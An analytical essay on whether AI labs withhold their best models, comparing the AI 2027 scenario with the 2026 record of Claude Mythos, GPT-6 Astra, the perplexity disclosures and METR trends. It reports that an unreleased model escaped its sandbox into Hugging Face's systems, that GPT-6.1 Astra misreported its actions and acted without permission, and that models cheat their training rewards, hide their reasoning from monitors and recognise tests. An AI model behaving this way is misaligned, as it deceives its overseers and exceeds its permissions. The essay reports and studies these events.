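A lab that kept its best model to itself and sold the results would need time to build that business. Anthropic's large customers use its models inside their own systems all day, on data they may not want to hand over to a contractor. The lab would also be responsible for the finished work. Software and financial trading would bring in money sooner than drugs. A drug that a model designs in 2027 would still need clinical trials, and the lab could run out of cash before it could sell the drug.

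Selling results doesn't free up many chips either, because the model still has to do the customers' work. This approach makes the most sense for a lab whose main worry is that competitors will copy or use its model. As models get better at whole jobs, customers may prefer to buy finished work, and then the lab could withhold its best model without giving up much revenue.

### Raising money on a promise

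Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will fund a lab with no product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and reached a reported valuation of $32 billion.

That is a lot of money for a small research group, but at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026 it would pay for about four weeks of compute. Safe Superintelligence is therefore evidence that investors will wait, but little evidence of whether they would pay for research on the scale of OpenBrain's. Its investors also backed a company that had never had customers, which is easier to explain to investors than a company that has stopped serving its customers.

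Anthropic is a better test of how much money a lab can raise on a promise. In the first half of 2026 it brought in $110.8 billion from financing, almost seven times its revenue. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trades in November briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. At that valuation, a company could cover the $67 billion annual loss in the flat-sales case by selling new shares worth about 3% of its value, or a year with no sales at all by selling about 7%.

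Those percentages assume that investors wouldn't mind the end of releases. If they took it as a sign of failure and the company's value fell by 90%, getting through a year without sales would mean giving up two-thirds of the company. Investors valued Anthropic so highly partly because its revenue was growing fast, so it can't assume they would pay as much without that growth. It would have to persuade them that the secret model was worth more than the lost sales, which might require showing the model to some of them.

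### What the listing changes

Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, so investors would soon notice if customers started leaving. They could sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money. Employees' shares would lose value too, and some employees might leave. A private lab with a few patient backers can avoid some of this pressure.

Anthropic's outside shareholders can't simply vote for a release, though. Under the structure described in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated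 purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors could defend withholding a dangerous model on those grounds, but they would have a harder time if their real reason was to get ahead.

The $79.4 billion from the share sale also gave Anthropic more time. Without it, the company would run out of cash about seven months earlier with no sales and about fourteen months earlier with flat sales. In the short run, the listing gave Anthropic enough money to ignore some of the pressure to sell its best model, though over several years it probably adds to that pressure, as is usually assumed.

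The plans Anthropic described to its new shareholders are closer to the scenarios than one might expect from a software company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", Anthropic's term for a future in which AI agents can build and train models themselves. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

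Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. It would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it wants any other limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. A lab could slow development without delaying a release, or delay a release without slowing development. But if Anthropic is as worried about competitors as this suggests, it will be reluctant to lose customers to them by holding back a finished model, unless the model helps its own research enough to make up for the loss.

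### Is AI 2027 a sales pitch?

The critic SE Gyges argues that *AI 2027* reads like a business plan OpenAI would show its investors. In the story, one American company gets ahead of everyone, and in one ending the government helps it take over its competitors' computing power. Only American AI has a chance of being safe, so what is good for safety is also good for the company. Gyges also doubts the research speedup on which the plan depends, and thinks nobody knows how much research would speed up with better coding models.

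A defender of the scenario replied that its authors explicitly deny recommending any of this and hope it won't happen. The defender added that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and that the story would work just as well with another company in the lead. Gyges answered that someone can leave a company over one disagreement and still share most of its assumptions. Readers may also take a forecast as advice, whatever its authors intended. Gyges also thinks a different company would behave differently. Google, for example, would be more likely to use a much better model internally and less likely to sell it directly to the public.

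The point about Google is the most useful one, and it makes withholding more plausible, since Google can afford it better than any other lab. The charge of salesmanship is harder to assess. *AI 2027* does make OpenBrain's finances look easy, because revenue triples in the year the company holds back its best models and investors never lose patience. A real finance director would worry about both assumptions. But the scenario also includes an ending in which OpenBrain's AI takes over the world, which a company's business plan wouldn't normally do.

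Even that is a weaker defence than it used to be. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, and investors bought a record amount of its shares. Scientific American reports that sceptics see business strategy in some of Anthropic's warnings, including a call for a pause days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. Frightening claims about AI can impress investors because they imply that the product is powerful.

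But a claim can help a company raise money and still be true. The runway example shows that at least one lab already has enough money to withhold its best model for a year, and it doesn't rely on anyone's forecast of superintelligence. If Gyges is right that the research speedup is exaggerated, a lab would gain less from withholding its model and be more likely to regret it.

### How long a lab could hold back

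OpenBrain withholds its new models from January to July 2027 while it keeps selling older ones. If Anthropic did the same and its sales fell by 10% a quarter over those six months, it would earn about $5 billion less than with flat sales, a small sum for a company with more than $200 billion. If its sales would otherwise have kept growing at 47% a quarter, it would give up about $33 billion, which is still less than half of what the share sale brought in.

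Anthropic could therefore afford to withhold models almost exactly as *AI 2027* describes, and could probably continue for another year if it occasionally released a small model. It could sell nothing at all for about a year before suppliers and lenders became nervous, and for two years at most. A lab with OpenAI's 2025 finances would need its investors' agreement much sooner. Google could continue as long as its other businesses did well and its shareholders tolerated it.

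In the example, Anthropic's annual costs jump from $89 billion to $135 billion in late 2027. By then it will need either much higher sales or a lot more money from investors, and both are easier to get with a good model on the market. If its executives expect to want to keep their best models secret for a year in 2028, they have a strong reason to keep selling their best models until then.

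## What have labs actually withheld, and for how long?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back for weeks or months. Neither has yet tried to keep its best model off the market for a year, though Anthropic has enough money to do so. As far as is known, neither company has said that it held a model back because it wanted it for its own research.

Labs rarely announce when their staff start using a model, so most of the starting dates below are the earliest on record. The true lags may be longer.

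### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the olympiad model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then two researchers from Brown University had built and published a copy. OpenAI sold no products at the time, so the delay cost it no revenue.

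OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It spent much of that time testing the model and training it to refuse harmful requests. In November 2022, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5, which much of the world took for the state of the art. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-3.5 in about the bottom tenth. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February 2023 without naming it, so some of the public used the model before its official release.

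In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek published a downloadable mathematics model that reached gold-medal level on the same problems. The public therefore got the ability from a competitor about four months after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek's release date matters more than OpenAI's for judging how far behind the public is.

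### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published unusually exact dates for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, staff first got an early version on 24 February 2026. The model had looked so capable in training that Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, the company announced the model and offered it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

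Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In about a month of tests, it found "thousands" of serious ones, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years in the OpenBSD operating system, could have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. At the time of the announcement, 99% of the flaws were unfixed, and Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had validated.

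The motive is plausible, since a general release would have given attackers the same tool before the repairs were ready. Withholding the model was also voluntary. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, did not require it to do so, so another lab with the same model and similar rules could have put it on sale.

Anthropic took one day to clear the model for its staff and six weeks to offer it to partners, and it never made the model generally available. The difference makes some sense if the main danger is deliberate misuse by outsiders. But Anthropic also reports that early internal versions took some problematic actions, and that it found faults in its safety processes only after staff had used the model.

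Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview, a substantially better model than any Claude model the public could buy. Any research gain this gave Anthropic was a side effect of withholding the model over hacking concerns. Anthropic judged that the model did not yet speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

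### The split into Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Vetted partners got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, programs that look for requests on dangerous subjects. When the cybersecurity classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

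By then 15 weeks had passed since Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. The public now had a model at least as good in most subjects, but not in cybersecurity, where Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits. The lag for this release therefore depends on the subject.

Fable 5 also has a classifier for frontier AI development, which matters more for the scenarios than its classifiers for biology and hacking. It covers work such as building pretraining pipelines, running training across many machines and designing AI chips. An Opus model takes over these requests too, according to Anthropic's description of the safeguard, which it revised two days after the launch. Anthropic says it is worried about speeding up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker protections. It describes the classifier as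 narrow and expects it not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

This restriction affects labs trying to build competing models, while Anthropic's own staff work with Mythos 5. It is an exception to the earlier point that Fable's safeguards mostly concern other subjects, and it covers the use that matters most in *AI 2027*. Patel suggested in December that released models might refuse to help with frontier machine-learning research. Anthropic had been doing a limited version of this since June.

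### Two Astra models

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking capabilities, but later sold it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay on 7 August, citing a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another OpenAI model had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

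That other model was also unreleased. Heath (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it escaped its sandbox, and OpenAI told Axios that Astra had no part in the exploits. So in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had at least two strong models that customers couldn't use, and the public learned of one because it broke into someone else's systems.

OpenAI slowed its own research as well as the launch. It announced that it had paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterward, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. These interruptions make it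 unlikely that OpenAI was using danger as an excuse to keep the model for research.

OpenAI started selling Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the delay became public. It limited the model to businesses at first (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Subscribers on the Pro plans, at $100 or $200 a month, started to get it the next day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, expected it to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following week. Although Astra crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed only weeks to satisfy itself that it could sell the model safely.

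OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

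These safety problems would also put off customers, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. A filter for dangerous questions wouldn't help, because the faults appear in ordinary tasks. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of later models instead of repairing GPT-6.1 Astra, which will probably never go on sale. Mowshowitz records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

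The same faults are a reason not to use the model inside the company, since a model that misleads customers can also mislead engineers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wants development to be safe in-house as well as after release. But cancelling a launch doesn't by itself stop a lab's staff from using the model.

### The models behind the proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He found it with Claude, and computer checks confirmed it. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had also helped produce proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems.

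The Claude model must have been running inside Anthropic for some time before 20 November, and no newer Claude model had gone on sale by early December, so its lag was at least two weeks and still growing. It may be one of the three internal models whose scores Kaplan published on 4 December. It may also be a variant for mathematics that Anthropic never intended to sell, in which case calling it "withheld" would be misleading.

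Nobody had proved the hypothesis with a public model. That is good evidence of a capability gap, but it isn't conclusive, because a public model might have proved it with the same guidance and computing power.

These cases look more like OpenBrain's behaviour than the others do, because the labs used strong models for research and didn't sell them. But that research was in mathematics and the labs publicised the results, whereas OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for research on its own algorithms and doesn't disclose it.

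### What the Axios sources add

Four days after the Riemann proof, Mills published the broadest claim so far about withheld models. More than two dozen sources said both companies have models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The sources also described the debate over keeping future models in-house. Some people would go further and stop training new models.

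One proposal is for companies to keep their best models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for fields such as science and mathematics. This resembles selling a model's results instead of access to it.

All of this is anonymous testimony. People who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't, and someone can be familiar with a debate without having used the model. Two dozen sources are strong evidence that the debate exists, because people generally know when their colleagues are arguing, but weaker evidence about how good the models are.

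Kaplan's figures, published ten days later, offer a partial check for Anthropic. Its best internal model leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, a clear lead but smaller than "far more powerful" suggests. Mills's sources may have exaggerated, or been thinking of a model that Kaplan left out. A general index may also understate the lead in mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research, which were among the fields where the sources described rapid advances.

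In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the main claim. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The worries in the report are about control. Sources described models that cheat to earn their training rewards, and models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety and release a dangerous model under commercial pressure. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the company keeps such a model in the lab out of self-interest. If either lab does restrict a model to internal use, the staff who argued for it may not have been trying to win a race.

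### The cases by motive

The table groups the cases by the main reason the lab gave. Where the date of first internal use is unknown, it shows the date by which the model must have existed.

| Main stated reason | Model | First known internal use | Release | Lag | What customers lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | GPT-2, full version | By 14 February 2019 | General, 5 November 2019 | Almost 9 months | Long passages of plausible prose |
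| Misuse | Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Restricted, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks to partners, 15 weeks until Fable 5 | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws |
| Misuse | Claude Mythos 5 | By 9 June 2026 | Restricted, 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 for everyone else | Unknown | Full abilities in hacking and biology |
| Misuse and misaligned actions | GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | General, in stages from 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Hacking at the Critical level |
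| Misaligned behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | Cancelled | None, but a successor came in November | Finishing hard tasks with less help |
| Testing and further training | GPT-4 | August 2022 | General, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | High marks in professional exams |
| Experimental model | OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | Unclear | About 4 months until a competitor's equivalent | Gold-medal olympiad mathematics |
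| Unclear | Claude research version | By 20 November 2026 | None by early December | At least 2 weeks | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Unclear | OpenAI's mathematics model | By 24 November 2026 | None by that date | Unknown | Proofs for hundreds of problems |

No lab said it withheld a model to use it for its own research. This is weak evidence, because a lab with that motive would probably give another reason, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. The labs' actions are better evidence. OpenAI interrupted its training, and Anthropic sold a safeguarded model of similar ability about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Neither action fits a company using safety as a pretext.

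The two models withheld for unclear reasons fit the research explanation best, and they are also the newest. Anthropic and OpenAI may release them, or something better, in January. If they don't, the case for the research explanation will get stronger with each month without a credible account of what is wrong with the models.

The table is also incomplete because it includes only models that a lab announced or a reporter heard about, not any that a lab kept secret. All the 2026 cases come from two companies. Google can better afford to withhold a model than either of them, so its absence from those cases doesn't prove that it releases everything.

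### Longer delays or wider gaps?

Delays have not lengthened in calendar time. OpenAI took almost nine months to publish GPT-2 and about seven months to release GPT-4. In 2026, customers waited 15 weeks for a Claude model that matched Mythos Preview in most subjects, and OpenAI held Astra back for 27 days after announcing the delay.

These lags start from different events. GPT-4's starts when OpenAI finished training it, while Mythos Preview's starts when staff got an early version. The Mythos Preview lag would be even shorter if counted from the finished model, so the comparison probably understates how much faster the labs have become. Astra's lag could be much longer than 27 days, because the date its engineers first used it isn't public.

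The models behind the proofs have short lags so far, partly because the labs built them recently. If neither company has released an equivalent by next summer, those lags will be longer than GPT-4's. Any comparison that leaves out unreleased models will make labs look quicker to release than they are.

A shorter delay can leave customers just as far behind if progress is faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which would make the three and a half months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 equal to about seven months at the older pace. GPT-4's lag in 2022 and 2023 was also about seven months. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies and METR's baseline begins only in March 2024.

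Kaplan's scores give a more direct estimate of the capability gap at Anthropic. In September, once Claude Opus 5.5 was on sale, the best internal model was at most 4.4 points ahead of the public ones. By November the gap had grown to 6.9 points.

The three internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, the September gap equaled at most five or six weeks of Anthropic's progress and the later gap about two months, so the gap widened during the autumn. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and a new release can close much of the gap in a day. If Anthropic had launched its November model in December, the same figures would have looked like ordinary launch preparation.

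At double speed, Anthropic's two months equal about four months of ordinary progress, far less than the 17 months OpenBrain gains in the first half of 2027.

Patel expects both the delay and the gap to grow. The record already supports a growing gap, because faster research has made each month of delay matter more even if labs behave as before. Longer delays would require labs to change their behaviour, and the completed cases from 2026 don't show such a change. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the debate that Mills describes are early signs that delays could lengthen, but because labs are worried about control, not because launches get in the way of research, as Patel expects.

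### *AI 2027* against the calendar

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells its best finished model for most of 2026. *AI 2027* describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than its forecast for later years, because AI has not yet changed the pace of research very much in that period. As of early December 2026, we can compare most of that period, and some events the scenario places later, with what happened.

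| Event | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| A lab publicly declines to release its best model | January 2027 | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
| A lab sells a limited version of a model that it otherwise withholds | July 2027 | June 2026, Claude Fable 5 |
| A leading lab announces general intelligence, or something close to it | July 2027 | September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra |
| Insiders' fears about unreleased models reach the press | October 2027 | November 2026 |
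| A lab keeps its best model mainly to speed up its own research | January 2027 | No known case by early December 2026 |
| A leading lab releases nothing new for about six months | January to July 2027 | No known case by early December 2026 |

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview nine months before OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 in AI 2027, and it sold a limited version 13 months before OpenBrain does. The danger also came earlier than in the scenario. OpenBrain's safety team worries in January 2027 that Agent-2 might escape, while an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in the summer of 2026, though escaping a test environment is much less than surviving on the internet unaided.

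The events are less similar than their dates suggest. OpenBrain's limited version is a smaller, weaker model, while Fable 5 has the same weights as the model Anthropic restricts. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, whereas OpenAI said only that Astra meaningfully approximates it, as Ruberry reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did tell the press that he personally thinks "we're there", according to Horne. OpenAI was also describing a model it was putting on sale, not one it was keeping to itself.

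The reasons for withholding models also differed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety reason is mostly a pretext. But Anthropic had thousands of unpatched flaws to worry about, and OpenAI gave up research time when it delayed Astra. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that a lab would describe its best model as too dangerous to sell, but on the evidence from 2026, it was too cynical about the reasons.

It also predicted more secrecy than there has been. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for a model the public couldn't buy, and both labs advertised proofs by unreleased models. Real labs have found some value in publicizing the models they withhold.

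No leading lab is yet known to have stopped selling new models in order to use them as researchers, which is the central event in these scenarios. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so its customers never waited much more than three months for a new model. OpenAI released one Astra model in September and another in November.

January 2027 is also still a month away, and real progress may be slower than the scenario. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, 21 months before Agent-2 arrives in it. The AI Futures Project has estimated that progress is running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months become 23 to 30, which would put the decision to withhold Agent-2 between March and October 2027.

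## What can the public learn about a model it cannot use?

Labs publicised several of the models they withheld in 2026, so the public knew much more about them than it knows about Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. But people who know about a model may know only that it exists. They may also know what it can do from test scores or work it has produced, or they may have used it, which is how most of us judge software.

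After the Riemann proof, anyone who read the news knew that Anthropic had a strong unreleased model and knew of one impressive thing it had done. But nobody outside the company could try it on a tax return or a badly worded question. That experience is hard to replace, because published scores cover only the tasks somebody thought to test.

### Proofs, accidents and leaks

When a lab publishes a proof produced by a secret model, anyone can check it and learn that the model can do at least that much, given enough guidance and computing power. The proof doesn't show how much guidance the model needed or how often it failed at other problems. Even if the lab publishes hundreds of proofs, it has chosen which ones to publish, and the model might still be poor at other work, such as running a small business.

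Outsiders can also look for a model's effects across many public discoveries. In August 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. In principle, this method could detect the effects of an unannounced model, but only if the lab publishes what the model finds. It would miss OpenBrain's discoveries with Agent-2 because they would never enter the records.

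Accidents can reveal abilities that a lab did not plan to show. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face tested its hacking ability more realistically than most benchmarks do. But the public hears only about incidents that someone notices and reports, and the company usually writes the first account. Incidents are also a biased sample, because they leave out withheld models that behave well or successfully hide their misbehaviour.

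Leaks can expose what a company least wants to discuss, but some reveal more about a model than others. The sources in the November Axios report described arguments among staff and called the internal models "far more powerful", which is hard to quantify. In *AI 2027*, the newspaper story about Agent-4 cites evaluations of its skill with biological weapons, its persuasiveness and its ability to do most white-collar jobs, so readers would learn a good deal about its abilities without having used it.

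### What companies and evaluators publish

Companies publish their most detailed descriptions of models at launch. Anthropic wrote a long system card for Mythos Preview, but it was offering that model to partners. A lab has less reason to write such a document for a model that only its own staff will use. Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap by assessing the danger from the company's models as of a certain date, whether or not a launch is coming. Anthropic still decides what to leave out of the public version.

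A company has to be more careful in a securities filing, since investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic's warning to investors that it might soon reach its threshold for accelerated research was one of the clearer public hints about its internal progress. But filings contain little about what a particular model can do, and lawyers often warn investors about things that may never happen. OpenAI has not yet gone public, and Alphabet, which is public, is so large that it might not consider one unreleased model important enough to mention.

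An outside evaluator can check a lab's claims for everyone else. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk from each company as a whole, using information requested from the company, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. This suits withheld models better than testing before a launch, because it doesn't depend on a launch that may never come. The approach has limits. In its work at Anthropic a year later, METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and readers can't see much of its evidence.

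Even with full access to a model, tests of its behaviour could mislead, since it might behave well only because it suspects a test. In a November 2026 note from METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from tests of ability, often because something in the test looks fake. The experience of ordinary customers is valuable partly because so many of them use the model for real work.

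### The perplexity figures

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a perplexity score, which labs had treated as a trade secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

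OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was the first to publish figures, which included an unreleased model from November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, which Kaplan did four days later.

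Kaplan's figures cover three unreleased internal models. The table shows them beside Anthropic's two most recent large public models, using the figures as 机器之心 reported them.

| Anthropic model | Status in early December | Loss | Benchmark index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, August 2026 | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, September | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
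| Claude Fable 5.2 | Released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, November | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan also confirmed that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic has deployed internally. If the people who spoke to Axios had a much better Anthropic model in mind, the company must not have deployed it internally yet.

Which public model first caught up with the August one depends on the measure. Opus 5.5 was the first to pass it on the benchmark index, but no public model passed it on loss until Fable 5.2. The index is probably the better guide to what customers could do, because loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. What a model learns there can outweigh a higher loss. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 had a clearly higher loss than GPT-4.5, at 0.902 against 0.876, but scored 149 on Anthropic's index against GPT-4.5's 137.

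Outsiders can't use loss to compare the two companies either. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code, and labs differ in their test data and in how they divide text into pieces. Loss is more useful for comparing models from the same company. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The gap between the two models is about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate, but would have been 16 months at the earlier rate.

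It is much harder to say what those ten weeks would mean to someone using the model. METR found that progress on benchmarks had not sped up nearly as much as reductions in loss, and Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Before these disclosures, outsiders often judged secret models by the computing power used to train them, which they can partly estimate from a company's chips and electricity use. This method now looks unreliable. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says people tend to overestimate the computing power behind its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. A foreign government that watched Anthropic's data centres could therefore miss a large improvement.

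### Why trend lines run late

Forecasters mostly rely on charts of released models. One of the best known shows the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then gives each task to a model six times. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long tasks at the horizon take a person, and the model usually finishes them much sooner.

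METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models. METR tests some models before release, but it publishes a result only once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. It warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Testing takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how these delays add up. Anthropic's staff started using an early version on 24 February 2026, four days after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to the chart. In April METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It added Mythos Preview on 8 May, more than ten weeks after the model's first internal use. METR was generous in counting the model as public, since only Anthropic's partners could use it.

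The faster the horizon is growing, the further behind a delay leaves the public. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and the public gets each model *L* months late, the best internal model's horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the best public one's. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, gives about three and a half months for models released in 2025. The table applies both doubling times to a short delay and to two of the lags from 2022–2026.

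| Release lag | Internal horizon compared with public, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| 15 weeks (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 2 times | 4 times |

Forecasters can use the public chart as it is to predict what customers will be able to buy, but to predict what a lab will have internally, they need to move every date earlier by the release lag. The internal forecast is what matters for *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues use METR's trend to help predict when OpenBrain will have an AI that can do all its coding.

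A constant lag shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but a growing lag also makes the slope too low. Suppose the true horizon doubles every three and a half months, but over one year labs go from releasing models three months late to nine months late. Public models would then gain only six months of progress in that year. The horizon would seem to double every seven months, and people would reasonably conclude that AI progress had slowed to its old speed. If labs stopped releasing better models altogether, the line would go flat, just as it would if research had failed.

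Kaplan's index scores suggest that something like this happened at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Fable 5.1, released in August, scored 174.6, so the best public score rose by 4.8 points by November. The best internal score rose by 10.5 points in the same three months. A forecaster who saw only the released models would have estimated Anthropic's rate of progress at less than half the internal rate. These scores cover only a handful of models over one season, and Anthropic could close most of the gap by releasing the November model. But extending the two trends for a year would produce very different predictions.

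The tasks behind METR's chart are also too easy for the newest models. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and Mythos Preview had already reached at least that. Even if a lab now let METR test a much stronger internal model and publish the result, the chart couldn't show how much stronger it was. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Its evidence comes from public models, and it appeared on 20 November, the same day that Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

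Better tests wouldn't completely solve this. In a June 2026 text reposted by the Chinese website 53AI, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the labs. The argument is correct, though it suits Anthropic, which decides how much of its own evidence to share. A benchmark can show that a model writes good code, but not how much a thousand copies of it have contributed to developing the next model.

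### What people believe about AI

Most Americans have used a released model. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Only 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought it would never affect them significantly.

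By then METR had found that Mythos Preview could do software tasks that take a skilled person at least two working days. The 16% may have underestimated AI, but a retired person who knows all about Mythos Preview could still be right to expect little change at home. Using a chatbot every week doesn't teach people much about the best models on sale. Someone who asks for recipes and help with emails has no reason to find out that the same model can write a working program.

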